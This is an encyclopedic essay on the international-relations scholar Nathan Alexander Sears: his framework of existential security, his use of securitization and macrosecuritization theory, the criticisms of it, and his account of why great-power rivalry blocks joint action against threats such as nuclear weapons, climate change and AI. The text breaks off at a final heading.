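# Nathan Alexander Sears on existential security and great-power politics

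## Sears's career and the theories he drew on

Nathan Alexander Sears (1987–2023) was a Canadian scholar of international relations. He studied what he called anthropogenic existential threats, which are dangers of human origin that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. He included nuclear war, climate change, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence among them. Sears wanted security policy to put the survival of humanity first, a framework he named "existential security". In his doctoral dissertation, he attributed states' failure to do so mainly to rivalry between the great powers.

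Sears took a master's degree in 2011 at Carleton University in Ottawa, according to a letter by Teddy Samy, who directed the university's school of international affairs. He taught for four years at the Universidad de Las Américas in Quito, Ecuador, and returned to Canada in 2016 for a doctorate at the University of Toronto. In Global Policy's *Two meetings*, a colleague who met him in the first week of the doctorate recalls that his ideas about why great powers handle existential risks badly were just taking shape. He spent 2019–2020 as a fellow in the research and foresight division of Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry. His article on existential security appeared in 2020 in an early-career series of the journal *Global Policy*. *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears* (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023) describes it as the most cited piece in the series. He defended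 his dissertation in October 2022. On 15 March 2023 he presented its theory at the International Studies Association's convention in Montréal, and he died in a fire there the next day. He had been planning to turn the dissertation into a book.

### Anarchy, great powers and the balance of power

Scholars of international relations use the word anarchy to mean only that no authority stands above states. A shopkeeper whose neighbour robs him can go to the police and the courts, but a government whose neighbour invades has no comparable authority to call, so it relies on its own army and any allies it can find. The states with the most military and economic strength are called great powers. When one of them grows strong enough to dominate the rest, others tend to arm themselves or form alliances to hold it back, as the European monarchies did against Napoleon. This is called the balance of power.

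Anarchy can produce rivalry even among governments that want only to be left alone. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the study of security, explains this through what scholars call the security dilemma. When one state strengthens its defences, its neighbours cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defence or attack, so they take precautions of their own, and everyone ends up less safe. John Herz, a German-born American political scientist, gave the classic statement of the dilemma in 1950. He later became one of the first in his discipline to write about nuclear weapons as a danger to the human species.

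The reading list of a twelve-session course Sears taught at Toronto in the summer of 2021 is a good record of what he took from this literature. His syllabus, *Topics in International Politics II, Great Power Politics* (2021), defines great power politics as the political relations between the most powerful states, and the second session covers why those states compete. Students had to read John Mearsheimer, a realist, meaning that he explains world politics by the struggle of states for power and survival under anarchy. Mearsheimer holds that great powers gather as much power as they can because no state can be sure of another's intentions. Alongside Mearsheimer, Sears recommended a 1992 article by Alexander Wendt, who argued that anarchy by itself compels nothing, and that states become enemies or friends through what they learn to believe about each other. Sears also assigned an article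 by Shunji Cui and Barry Buzan on "great power management", the idea that the strongest states share some responsibility for keeping international order.

Much of Sears's later argument depends on whether Mearsheimer or Wendt is right. On Mearsheimer's view, great powers will nearly always put their rivalry ahead of a danger to everyone, while Wendt's view allows that they could come to see such a danger as more urgent. Judging by its abstract, the dissertation allows for both views, since its causes include the distribution of power and political leaders' beliefs about threats. Sears had already written about a similar combination in a 2017 review of neoclassical realism, a school that starts from the distribution of power among states but holds that domestic politics and leaders' perceptions determine how a government responds to it.

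Ten of the course's twelve sessions cover the field's traditional topics: war, alliances, geography, trade, ideology, and grand strategy. Students wrote an essay on whether China's rise would be peaceful, and over several sessions they played the governments of rival powers in a game about the Asia-Pacific. Only the last two sessions are about existential risk, one on nuclear weapons and one on "the 'Age of Existential Threats'", with climate change and artificial intelligence as its cases. The closing seminar question was how great power politics worsens or eases the existential risks facing humanity. A syllabus shows what a teacher thinks students need, which is weaker evidence than a published argument, but the order of the sessions matches Sears's own move from studying rivalry between states to studying human extinction.

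### Securitization

Securitization, one of the theories he relied on most, is missing from that syllabus. Buzan, one of its founders, appears there several times, but for his work on great powers, China and military technology. The theory came out of a dispute over what the word "security" should cover. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* describes the two camps that formed after the Cold War. "Narrowers" kept to the security of the state and mostly to military questions, while "wideners" wanted to include non-military threats that affected people rather than states.

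Buzan and Ole Wæver, at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, took a different approach, which they developed with colleagues and which became known as the Copenhagen School. They kept the old idea that security concerns survival, but asked how an issue comes to count as a matter of survival. In a 1998 book with Jaap de Wilde, they described this process as a fixed sequence. A securitizing actor, usually someone influential such as a minister, declares that something with a claim to survive, called the referent object, faces a threat to its existence. An audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite, has to accept the claim. If it does, the actor can take extraordinary measures that the ordinary rules of politics would not permit.

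Critical Legal Thinking illustrates this with road deaths. Far more people die each year in traffic accidents than in terrorist attacks, yet governments deal with traffic through speed limits, insurance and other routine measures. Since September 2001, many governments have presented terrorism as a threat to the survival of their societies. Enough of the public and the political class agreed for those governments to suspend civil rights, build large surveillance programmes and go to war. On this theory, the difference arises because someone made that claim about terrorism and an audience accepted it, not because of the number of deaths.

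The Copenhagen School treats the claim as a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for words that do something as well as describe something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding changes their legal position by saying it. Similarly, a president who calls an enemy a threat to the nation's existence tries to lift the issue out of ordinary debate. Buzan and his colleagues call this attempt a securitizing move, and call it securitization only if the audience accepts it. Sears needed this distinction because he studied a series of moves that had little effect. Scientists and some politicians warned of a danger to all of humanity, but states carried on much as before.

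The founders of securitization theory were wary of securitization because they thought it let governments escape legal and political restraint, and they generally preferred to return issues to normal politics. Sears, by contrast, thought some threats that had not been securitized should be. Other critics of the Copenhagen School make a similar argument about the climate crisis, which they say is grave enough to warrant securitization.

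The other difficulty is that securitization theory leaves open whether a threat is real. In the theory, an issue becomes a security problem when people succeed in presenting it as one. Sears, however, thought nuclear arsenals and a warming climate were dangerous whatever anyone said about them. The two positions are compatible if physics, biology and climate science are used to judge the danger and the theory is used only to explain how governments respond. But Sears was still using a theory of how people come to agree on threats to explain why they fail to agree on threats he already believed in, and a strict follower of the Copenhagen School might object to that use.

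Scholars of securitization also disagree about what kind of theory it is. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, distinguishes a "philosophical" reading, close to Wæver's own, from a "sociological" one. The philosophical reading concerns what the act of speaking does, for instance to the rights and duties of those involved, while the sociological reading concerns audiences, circumstances, and why some claims persuade and others do not. Wæver has resisted turning the theory into a list of causes of securitization because he thinks this would replace political responsibility with causality. Sears's dissertation, which identifies the conditions under which great powers fail to act for humanity, is closer to the sociological reading.

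### Macrosecuritization

In most studies of securitization, the referent object is a state or a nation. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) call this the middle level of world politics, between individuals and the international system as a whole. The Copenhagen School had expected most securitization to happen at this level because states and nations can easily present each other as threats, and because it is hard to find an audience for claims about the security of single persons or the entire system. Buzan and Wæver ask whether the school had overlooked something between the middle and system levels, and they introduce the term macrosecuritization for securitization on that larger scale. It has the same elements as other securitization, but its referent object is larger than any one state.

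The standard example of a macrosecuritization is the Cold War, in which each side claimed to defend a whole way of life against the other. Buzan (2006), in *Will the 'global war on terrorism' be the new Cold War?*, raised the possibility of a successor. In cases like these, the large scale makes the old problem worse, because a worldwide struggle against an enemy absorbs smaller conflicts. Sears was interested in the rarer kind, in which humankind as a whole must be protected.

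Other scholars had already studied securitization of that kind. Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet?*, argues that the Doomsday Clock is an example. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the clock nearer to or further from midnight to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. The scientists make the securitizing move, and the referent object is the whole globe. Climate change is another example. Kristensen and Mortensgaard, in *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, find that the idea of a planetary climate threat shapes how people perceive the ice sheet, both in Greenland and on coasts far away.

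Both reasons for expecting securitization to stay at the middle level apply to these examples. It is harder to rally people against a warming atmosphere than against a rival nation. And although the atomic scientists can address the public of every country, there is no world government to accept their claim and order extraordinary measures. Sears's dissertation gives that role to the great powers because there is no one else to fill it.

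### Between existential risk studies and security studies

Sears worked between two groups of scholars who had seldom read each other's work. Existential risk studies is a small field that began in the early 2000s with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential. Toby Ord, another philosopher, is among the field's best-known writers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, observe that the field constantly used the terms "risk" and "security" but had hardly examined either. Its definitions dealt with the scale or probability of a catastrophe, and it treated security simply as a good thing that humanity should have more of.

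Hobson and Corry think this had consequences, and they give Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019 as an example. Bostrom argued that some future invention might make mass destruction so easy that only very thorough policing and stronger global governance could prevent it. Hobson and Corry think he accepted planetary surveillance without asking what security measures do to politics. Sears made the paper required reading for the last session of his course. According to Hobson and Corry, Sears's 2020 article was the first in the field to apply an explicit theory of security, securitization, to existential risk.

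In the same article, however, Sears complained that security scholars had no "theoretical and policy framework" for existential threats to humanity (quoted in Hobson and Corry). His complaint is fair about policy but needs some qualification about theory, because the concept of macrosecuritization was already available and a few writers had seen the problem as soon as there were nuclear weapons.

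Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, traces the idea of existential security to the nuclear realists, later historians' name for John Herz, the philosophers Günther Anders and Bertrand Russell, and the critic of technology Lewis Mumford. They concluded that in the nuclear age people could be secure only by going beyond national security. Hans Morgenthau and Reinhold Niebuhr, two founders of American realism, came to see some form of world government as the way out. Morgenthau argued in 1961 that nuclear death changed the meaning of human existence, and complained that people still thought of it as just more of the destruction they already knew. Sears assigned his students Morgenthau's textbook account of the balance of power. For the session on nuclear weapons, he recommended Herz's 1959 book and Campbell Craig's history of how Niebuhr,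 Morgenthau and Kenneth Waltz reacted to the prospect of total war.

Daniel Deudney, an American political theorist whose work also appears in the syllabus, was probably the living scholar closest to Sears. Deudney developed historical security materialism, which holds that the destructive technology of a period determines which forms of political organization can keep people safe. According to the abstract, Sears adopted this approach in "International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats", his other main article of 2020.

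Sears's contacts with existential risk researchers came mostly through the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Haydn Belfield, who worked there and met Sears in 2019, describes them in *Nathan Sears* (2023). The pandemic prevented Sears from visiting in March 2020 as planned, so he presented his paper on existential security remotely that May. The discussion centred on securitization. Belfield grants that it may be necessary to get governments to act and cooperate, but calls it dangerous because the appeal to survival can also justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies. The debate continued and led to a draft paper arguing against Sears.

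## Existential security: protecting humanity instead of the state

Sears set out his framework for security policy in "Existential Security", his 2020 article in *Global Policy*. Its abstract begins by claiming that humankind faces a growing range of anthropogenic existential threats. The term excludes asteroids and volcanoes, which humans do not cause. Bostrom's "existential risk" includes a catastrophe short of extinction only if it permanently destroys humanity's potential, while Sears's wording would also include a collapse of civilization from which later generations recovered.

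Sears takes "security" to mean protecting some referent object from threats to its survival, and he thinks the meaning stays the same whatever that object is. Hobson and Corry quote him as calling this logic "unchanged by variation in its empirical content". On this view, a danger to the survival of humankind is a security problem in the same sense that an invasion is.

Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, reviews several scholars who do not equate security with survival. Ken Booth called security "survival-plus", because people can be alive and still unable to live as they choose. Bill McSweeney granted that people have to be alive before they can do anything else, but thought this gave survival priority only in an "uninteresting sense". A household has to eat first too, but it would be foolish to spend all its income on food. Sears can accept McSweeney's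 point if he claims only that governments give extinction far less attention than it deserves. But that claim depends on how likely and how severe the dangers are, and the definition of security adds little to it.

*Critical human security studies* explains that conventional security rests on the military defence of territory against outside threats, while human security puts the individual first. According to the abstract, Sears found serious limitations in both frameworks and thought that the national security frame could even make existential threats worse. For example, a government that regards a dangerous technology as a matter of national security has a reason to develop it before its rivals do. Human security has a different limitation, because a state could protect each of its citizens from hunger, disease and crime and still leave in place a small yearly chance of a war that would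 kill them all. Lewis-Jones, who has developed Sears's framework since his death, adds that extinction would also mean the loss of all future generations.

Sears concluded that security policy needs a third framework, one that treats humankind as the thing to be protected. A sceptic could reply that the state-centred framework only needs a longer time horizon, since no state would survive human extinction.

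### The three frameworks and nuclear deterrence

Hobson and Corry report that Sears compared the frameworks by scale, referent object, priority threats and means. The table uses those headings and gives typical examples. The last row applies each framework to nuclear deterrence as an illustration.

| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The state | The individual | Humankind |
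| Scale | One country and its allies | Persons and communities | The whole world |
| Threats that come first | Attack by other states | Hunger, disease, violence | Civilizational collapse or extinction of human origin |
| Usual means | Armed forces, alliances | Aid, public health, legal rights | Extraordinary joint action by states |
| Nuclear deterrence (illustration) | Acceptable if it prevents attack | Objectionable for the harm it does to people now | Unacceptable if it leaves a real chance of global catastrophe |

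Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so a defence minister can point to a good record. But someone who wants humanity to survive indefinitely has to think about the long run. Nobody knows how likely deterrence is to fail in any given year, but if the chance were one per cent, the chance of at least one failure in fifty years would be about 40 per cent.

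Human security covers people whom the other two frameworks tend to miss. Considine notes that states have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. The American tests in the Pacific between 1946 and 1958 had a combined force equal to 1.6 Hiroshima bombs a day for twelve years. Those explosions harmed the people who lived nearby without endangering the species, so a policy aimed only at preventing human extinction would give that harm little weight.

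The example also shows a limit of Sears's method. Someone who accepts humankind as the referent object can still defend deterrence by arguing that without it, the great powers would fight large conventional wars and rebuild their nuclear arsenals during them. Considine observes that supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons both appeal to survival. Under Sears's framework, they would have to argue about everyone's survival, but they would still need evidence about what makes nuclear war more or less likely.

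### New means of destruction, old institutions

In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (published online in 2020 and in print in 2021), Sears gave a historical reason to stop putting national security first. He worked from Deudney's historical security materialism, in which a period's destructive technology, the "forces of destruction", determines what can keep people safe. The vocabulary echoes Karl Marx, who thought that a society's forces of production shape its politics and ideas, and that a growing contradiction between the two leads to upheaval.

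City walls are a simple example. For centuries a good wall could protect a small town. Once armies had heavy cannon it no longer could, whatever the townspeople believed, and the town had to find other protection or submit to a larger state.

Sears thought that humanity's new capacity to destroy itself was a change of this kind, a material "revolution". The nuclear case shows how fast such a change can come. Considine cites figures that put the United States arsenal at 832 nuclear weapons in 1952 and 12,305 in 1959. In the same decade, both superpowers tested thermonuclear bombs, which could kill tens of millions of people, whereas the first atomic bombs could kill millions. They also developed missiles to carry thermonuclear bombs between continents in minutes. Eisenhower began to ask what would be left of either country after three days, instead of how much damage his forces could do to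 the enemy.

Sears argued that states still protected themselves through war, military force and the balance of power, which he called "modes of protection". Alliances could hold back Napoleon, but they cannot stop climate change, and in a nuclear war the losing side can do as much damage as the winner. The world is also still divided into nation-states under anarchy, each in charge of its own territory, although a pathogen or the smoke from burning cities would cross every border. Under the doctrines of national security, self-help and power politics, which he called "security ideologies", leaders are still expected to put their own state first. Sears contrasted these doctrines with the "survival interdependence" of humanity, meaning that no state can make itself safe from existential threats alone. He concluded that security is now better understood as the survival of humanity.

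An obvious difficulty is that the old institutions have lasted. Considine points out that some scholars of the nuclear revolution expected a world state to replace them, but that the world has since seen "neither a world state nor apocalypse". Strategists fitted nuclear weapons into the existing system through deterrence. A defender of Sears could answer that an arrangement may be unsafe for a long time before it fails. Lewis-Jones makes much the same point, citing the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas on "nuclear luck". This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because eighty years without a nuclear war would fit it as well as a catastrophe would.

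Sears also applied the idea to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life probably exists elsewhere in the universe although nobody has found evidence of it. His solution was an "anarchy-technology dilemma", in which civilizations learn to destroy themselves before they build the political structures that could prevent it.

### Great powers as states that could destroy humanity

In a 2021 paper, which Belfield describes in *Nathan Sears*, Sears set aside the usual measures of a great power and defined one as a state whose national capabilities constitute an existential threat to humankind. According to the abstract, he measured China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States on nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. China, Russia and the United States met the standard, so he called the system multipolar.

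This definition is attractive partly because it connects power with responsibility. The abstract mentions the "differential responsibility" of the great powers and the possibility of their managing existential threats together. Germany and Japan do not meet the definition despite their large economies, while Russia does, presumably because of its nuclear arsenal.

But Sears tests states one at a time, and some of the worst dangers come from several states together. India fails the test, and Pakistan, its most likely opponent in a nuclear war, was not among the eight. Lewis-Jones cites research suggesting that even a regional nuclear war could kill as many people as the Second World War and alter the climate. Global warming likewise results from the combined emissions of every country. A list of the three most dangerous states would therefore be a poor guide to which states must take part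 in a solution, and it would not show which ones have the money and technology to help.

The test also leaves out engineered pathogens, although Sears counted them among the existential threats. Belfield mentions that the Soviet Union once ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. Pathogens are relevant partly because non-state groups might use them. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) ask in *Existential Terrorism* whether terrorists could destroy humanity. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković discusses people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, whom Bostrom called the "apocalyptic residual", and suggests that totalitarian rule radicalizes many of them. The test also omits private companies, although they do much of the work on artificial intelligence. Belfield reports that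 the paper prompted further research on where the means of destruction are, who owns them, and whose interests they serve.

### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry question nearly every step of Sears's argument, beginning with the referent object. They argue that "humanity" makes a divided world look like a single body with a single interest. Some people produce far more of the danger than others, and some are far more exposed to it. Colonizers also often excluded the people they ruled from "humanity", treating them as "savages" who belonged to nature. Sears's paper on the great powers partly answers this objection because it names the states that produce most of the danger, but it doesn't show who is most exposed.

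Hobson and Corry also think that Sears treated risks as if they were threats. A threat is direct and close, like an army at the border, while a risk concerns the conditions under which harm might arise later, and such conditions are almost everywhere. Governments would have limited occasions to use emergency powers against an approaching missile, but powers against anything that could one day lead to a catastrophe could extend to laboratories, publishing and private life. This seems the most practical of the objections. It applies least to nuclear arsenals, which already exist and are ready for use, and much more to technologies that nobody has yet built. For those, Ćirković proposes a milder approach than surveillance: mapping possible technologies in advance to identify the dangerous ones.

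Hobson and Corry also criticize Sears's belief that the logic of security is the same at every scale. They argue that this logic took its present form around the 1940s, when governments, above all the American one, turned ministries of war into institutions of national security, and that it still tends to divide the world into "us" and "them". In the 1990s, Wæver had warned scholars about bringing this tendency into fields such as the environment. Applying the logic of security to the whole planet may also bring in the practices of national security, and perhaps the assumption that something like a global state should carry them out.

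Hobson and Corry ask who would declare that humanity was in danger and choose the remedy. They draw on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who held that the sovereign is whoever decides when normal rules no longer apply. They fear that a global security elite would decide, a "hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Sears's own findings strengthen this concern, because if only the great powers can act on the necessary scale, humanity's protectors would be the same three states that he identified as most able to destroy it. However, those states already have power over everyone's survival, and leaving matters as they are does not take it away.

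Sears had thought about part of this himself. In September 2020, a few months after his article came out, he sent Belfield an essay by Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury on white visions of the apocalypse. Belfield quotes his reflections on it. Sears noticed that his bibliographies contained "mostly white Anglo men like myself". He criticized the study of existential risk for focusing on the far future, which could lead scholars to overlook the present, including how indigenous societies have survived attempts to wipe them out. He wrote that the question becomes "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?", and admitted that his own work had downplayed differences to create a single humanity. He thought that communities might rank the threats differently and imagine different responses, so a global priority would need a truly global discussion.

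In these remarks, Sears conceded much of the first objection three years before Hobson and Corry published it. The remarks also create a problem for his framework, and he died before resolving it. Securitization is supposed to let leaders act quickly, but a discussion among all the world's communities would be slow and might never end in agreement.

### Nuclear abolition and the appeal to survival

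Lewis-Jones has developed the framework furthest in a single field, nuclear weapons. He argues that existential security probably requires abolishing them, because deterrence leaves humanity's survival uncertain, which the framework rules out. He mainly criticizes the order led by the United States. He sees alliances such as NATO as only extending national security to a larger group, which still arms itself against outsiders. As evidence of the danger, he cites a war game about Taiwan that researchers at a Washington think tank and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran fifteen times. Three of the games ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. The organizers wanted to study nuclear escalation, so three in fifteen is not an estimate of the chance in a real war, but the games do show that experienced people can fail to keep such a war limited.

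Lewis-Jones explains why states keep weapons that endanger them through ontological security, the idea that states want a stable sense of who they are as well as physical safety. In his account, deterrence is a dangerous routine, but it confirms a nuclear power's sense of itself, which disarmament would disturb. He even says that states which rely on deterrence cannot be acting to survive. This does not follow. A government may keep its weapons because it thinks disarmament would be riskier still, just as a patient may agree to a risky operation in order to survive.

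Lewis-Jones considers two proposals for leaving the present system. Campbell Craig argues for a world state with a monopoly on weapons of war, and Deudney for strict arms control without a world state. Lewis-Jones himself prefers "common security", an idea he traces to the Palme Commission of 1982, in which rivals seek safety with each other instead of against each other. The great powers would disarm but could keep their leading position, which might make the plan more acceptable to them but also brings it very close to the rule by a powerful few that worries Hobson and Corry. His version is also open to their first objection, since he says the framework dismisses the value of futures in which "advanced civilisation" has collapsed. People who live outside that civilization, or who have suffered from it, might value such futures differently.

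Sears presented existential security as an alternative to national security, whereas Lewis-Jones thinks it will succeed only if states see it as part of their national security. Belfield similarly writes that "existential security is national security". This position is politically sensible because governments answer to their own citizens. But it partly concedes the point of the sceptic who thought that national security needed only a longer view, and it leaves governments free to return to the old policy whenever that seems to serve the national interest.

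Considine does not discuss Sears, but her argument bears on his framework because she questions survival as a goal. She shows that nuclear-armed states already justify their weapons, and the possible use of them, by the need to protect the nation's existence or vital interests. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. A government may thus threaten everyone's survival in the name of protecting its own state. Considine doubts that replacing the state with humanity solves this. Disarmament campaigners have already made that change, for instance in the Humanitarian Pledge that followed a 2014 conference in Vienna. She grants that it takes more people and more kinds of harm into account, but thinks it still relies on the logic of survival.

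Her criticism is strongest against security defined as the survival of states. A leader can claim to risk a nuclear war for the nation's sake, but it is much harder to claim to fight one for humankind, which would suffer on both sides. Changing the referent object from the state to humanity therefore makes a difference to nuclear war, but it makes less difference to measures short of war, such as mass surveillance or control over research. A government could defend almost any of these by saying that humanity's survival depends on them, and Sears's definition of security sets no limit on what it could demand.

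## Why great powers fail to act together against threats to humanity

The great powers have agreed on extraordinary action against some dangers to humanity, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, but not against others, such as climate change. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield calls this contrast the "excellent puzzle" of Sears's dissertation. According to the abstract, Sears thought the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers reached a consensus or acted as rivals.

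Sears called the usual outcome macrosecuritization failure. He defined it as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue, such as a physicist on nuclear weapons, presents it as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do too little to "reduce or neutralize the danger". A case can count as a failure even if governments hold conferences and sign declarations about the threat.

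### How rivalry leads to failure

According to the abstract, no world body is able to "speak" and "do security" for humankind. The great powers therefore decide collectively whether a warning about a threat to humanity leads to action. Scientists who raise the alarm have to convince several governments at once, because a state that gives up a weapon alone may only weaken itself.

Two security narratives compete for the attention of great-power governments. In humanity securitization, the threat is the atomic bomb itself and the remedy is for all states to control it together, whereas in national securitization, the threat is a rival with a bomb and the remedy is to build a better one first. Governments can rarely do both, because joint control requires them to admit inspectors, while an arms race requires them to keep secrets. The security dilemma also helps the national narrative spread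 from one power to the next.

Sears identified three variables that influence which narrative prevails. The first is the stability of the distribution of power. Leaders of a state that is rising or falling quickly may worry that restraint now will leave them vulnerable to a rival later. The second is the power and interests of domestic securitizing actors, such as generals, scientists or weapons laboratories, and their influence over the audiences that matter within the state. The third is what political leaders believe about threats. Macrosecuritization fails when these conditions favour the national narrative, so that "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

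Sears tested the theory on two historical cases and on artificial intelligence. The next two accounts apply his variables to the general history of those two cases, and he may weigh the events differently in his own chapters.

### International control of atomic energy, 1942–1946

The United States built the bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before an arms race began, but they decided to keep the project secret. After Hiroshima, joint control of the bomb briefly became official policy. The first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, in January 1946, set up a commission to work towards eliminating atomic weapons.

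In March an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. No government would then have to trust a rival's word about what its factories made. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023), in *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?*, see the committee's report as an attempt to limit sovereignty for the sake of humankind. They admit that its language about protecting "mankind from the evils of atomic warfare" does not mention extinction.

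Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added a rule that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls afterwards. Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. In December the commission approved the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

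All three variables favoured national securitization. The war had eliminated Germany and Japan as great powers and exhausted Britain, and the American monopoly on the bomb was bound to end. Joint control would have required Washington to give up an advantage, while Moscow would have remained behind if it had accepted inspection before it had a bomb.

At home, the American scientists who wanted joint control had great prestige, but the army had run the project and guarded its secrets. A 2024 essay that applies Sears's theory to artificial intelligence describes the scientists as outmanoeuvred. In the Soviet Union, no one outside the leadership could campaign for control. As for beliefs, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears, argues that Truman was only half persuaded of the case for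 control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

Since every condition pointed the same way, the case fits the theory but cannot show which condition mattered most. If Stalin would have refused any plan, a more stable balance of power or more influential scientists in Washington might have made no difference.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1968–1972

In 1968 Britain proposed treating biological weapons separately from chemical ones, on which talks were making little progress. The next year Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States, saying that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. In its preamble, the states declare that they are acting "for the sake of all mankind".

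Conditions for cooperation were much better than in 1946. The two superpowers had roughly comparable nuclear forces, neither could expect to overtake the other soon, and they were already negotiating limits on their missiles. Biological weapons had few powerful defenders in Washington, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson could argue against them directly to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger. Nixon also believed the United States could do without them.

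But his reasons for believing this were largely national. His advisers thought the weapons were unpredictable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that a cheap means of mass killing would help poorer states more than it helped the United States. A president concerned only with American power could have made the same decision. Humanity securitization and national securitization led to the same policy here, so the first did not have to override the second.

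In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield questions whether the convention should count as a success at all, given that the Soviet Union broke it with a huge weapons programme. The treaty had no inspection system that could have exposed the programme.

This objection is hard to dismiss because Sears's own definition requires a response sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger. The convention confirmed the end of the American programme and gave other states a reason not to start one. But the Soviet programme grew after 1972, so the total danger may have grown too. Sears could count the case as a success only if by success he meant that the great powers had agreed on what to do, whether or not they then did it.

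The cheating does support another part of his argument. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, which suggests that fear of the rival persisted after the agreement.

### The ten cases

Sears also surveyed a wider set of cases. The 2024 essay on artificial intelligence lists ten and describes four as at least partial successes. The table uses that classification and adds what states did in each case.

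| Case | Outcome | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Negotiated at the United Nations, then entered an arms race |
| Nuclear proliferation | Success | Agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 |
| Biological weapons | Success | Agreed the convention of 1972 |
| Ozone hole | Success | Agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, from 1987 |
| Nuclear winter | Success | The superpowers began to cut their arsenals in the late 1980s |
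| Global warming | Failure | Signed a framework convention in 1992 without binding targets for emissions |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | Adopted a treaty in 2017 that no nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Artificial intelligence | Failure | Had agreed no joint limits when Sears finished in 2022 |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Set their own targets while emissions stayed high |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Missed the targets they had set for 2020 |

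The four successes show that failure is not inevitable, and Sears needed them for comparison. But in most of them the great powers gave up little they badly wanted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons while others promised not to acquire any. Chemical companies could replace the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The arms cuts of the late 1980s were a larger concession, but they also saved money and suited Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Controlling climate change or abolishing nuclear weapons, however, would require great powers to give up things they consider essential. The size of the sacrifice may therefore explain much of the pattern that Sears attributed to security narratives.

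Rivalry also explains some of the failures better than others. It clearly mattered in 1946, but it is hard to find a great power that let species disappear because it feared another. Farming, logging and fishing interests are a more likely cause. Climate change is also difficult to securitize for reasons Olaf Corry set out in 2012, including its long time horizon and the lack of a simple solution. A theory about great powers has to cover these cases to explain why states fail humanity in general, but rivalry may not be their main cause.

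Belfield also wonders why Sears left out the control of anti-missile defences, which Belfield considers an excellent example of great-power cooperation. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the superpowers agreed to keep these defences very small. A country with strong defences might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through them. Belfield cites a 1992 study by Emanuel Adler, who traced the treaty to ideas that American arms control experts developed and then spread to the Soviet Union.

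If Sears had included the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty among his cases, it would have counted as another success, but an awkward one, because each government could support it out of fear of the other's missile defenses, without putting humanity first. Such cooperation can end when a government sees its national interest differently, as happened when the United States withdrew in 2002. Even so, the treaty lasted thirty years, so fear of a rival does not always prevent powers from reducing a common danger.

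### Whether failure is true by definition

The 2024 essay claimed that if national securitization leads to macrosecuritization failure, it is "definitionally" dangerous. A reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Sears's term "macrosecuritization failure" already includes the failure to deal with the threat, so the conclusion seemed to be built into the wording.

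The author conceded that the sentence was badly worded but defended the argument behind it. The author argued that it is an open question whether the triumph of a national narrative causes macrosecuritization failure, and that Sears's case studies are the evidence that it does. In the author's view, only the step from failure to danger is true by definition. The author also called the definition slippery and could imagine a macrosecuritization that failed while governments still took effective action. The reader was not satisfied and thought such a definition would confuse any discussion.

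The reply is sound, since a doctor can define treatment failure as the patient not recovering and still ask whether a certain drug causes it. But the theory can become circular in another way. A historian who knows that an arms race followed may conclude from the race that the national narrative had prevailed, and then use the narrative to explain the race. To avoid this, the evidence about narratives has to come from before the decision, for example from what leaders said in private while they could still have chosen differently. Nixon's case shows why this matters, since he spoke publicly about mankind while much of the advice he received was about American advantage.

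### Treating threats as permanent

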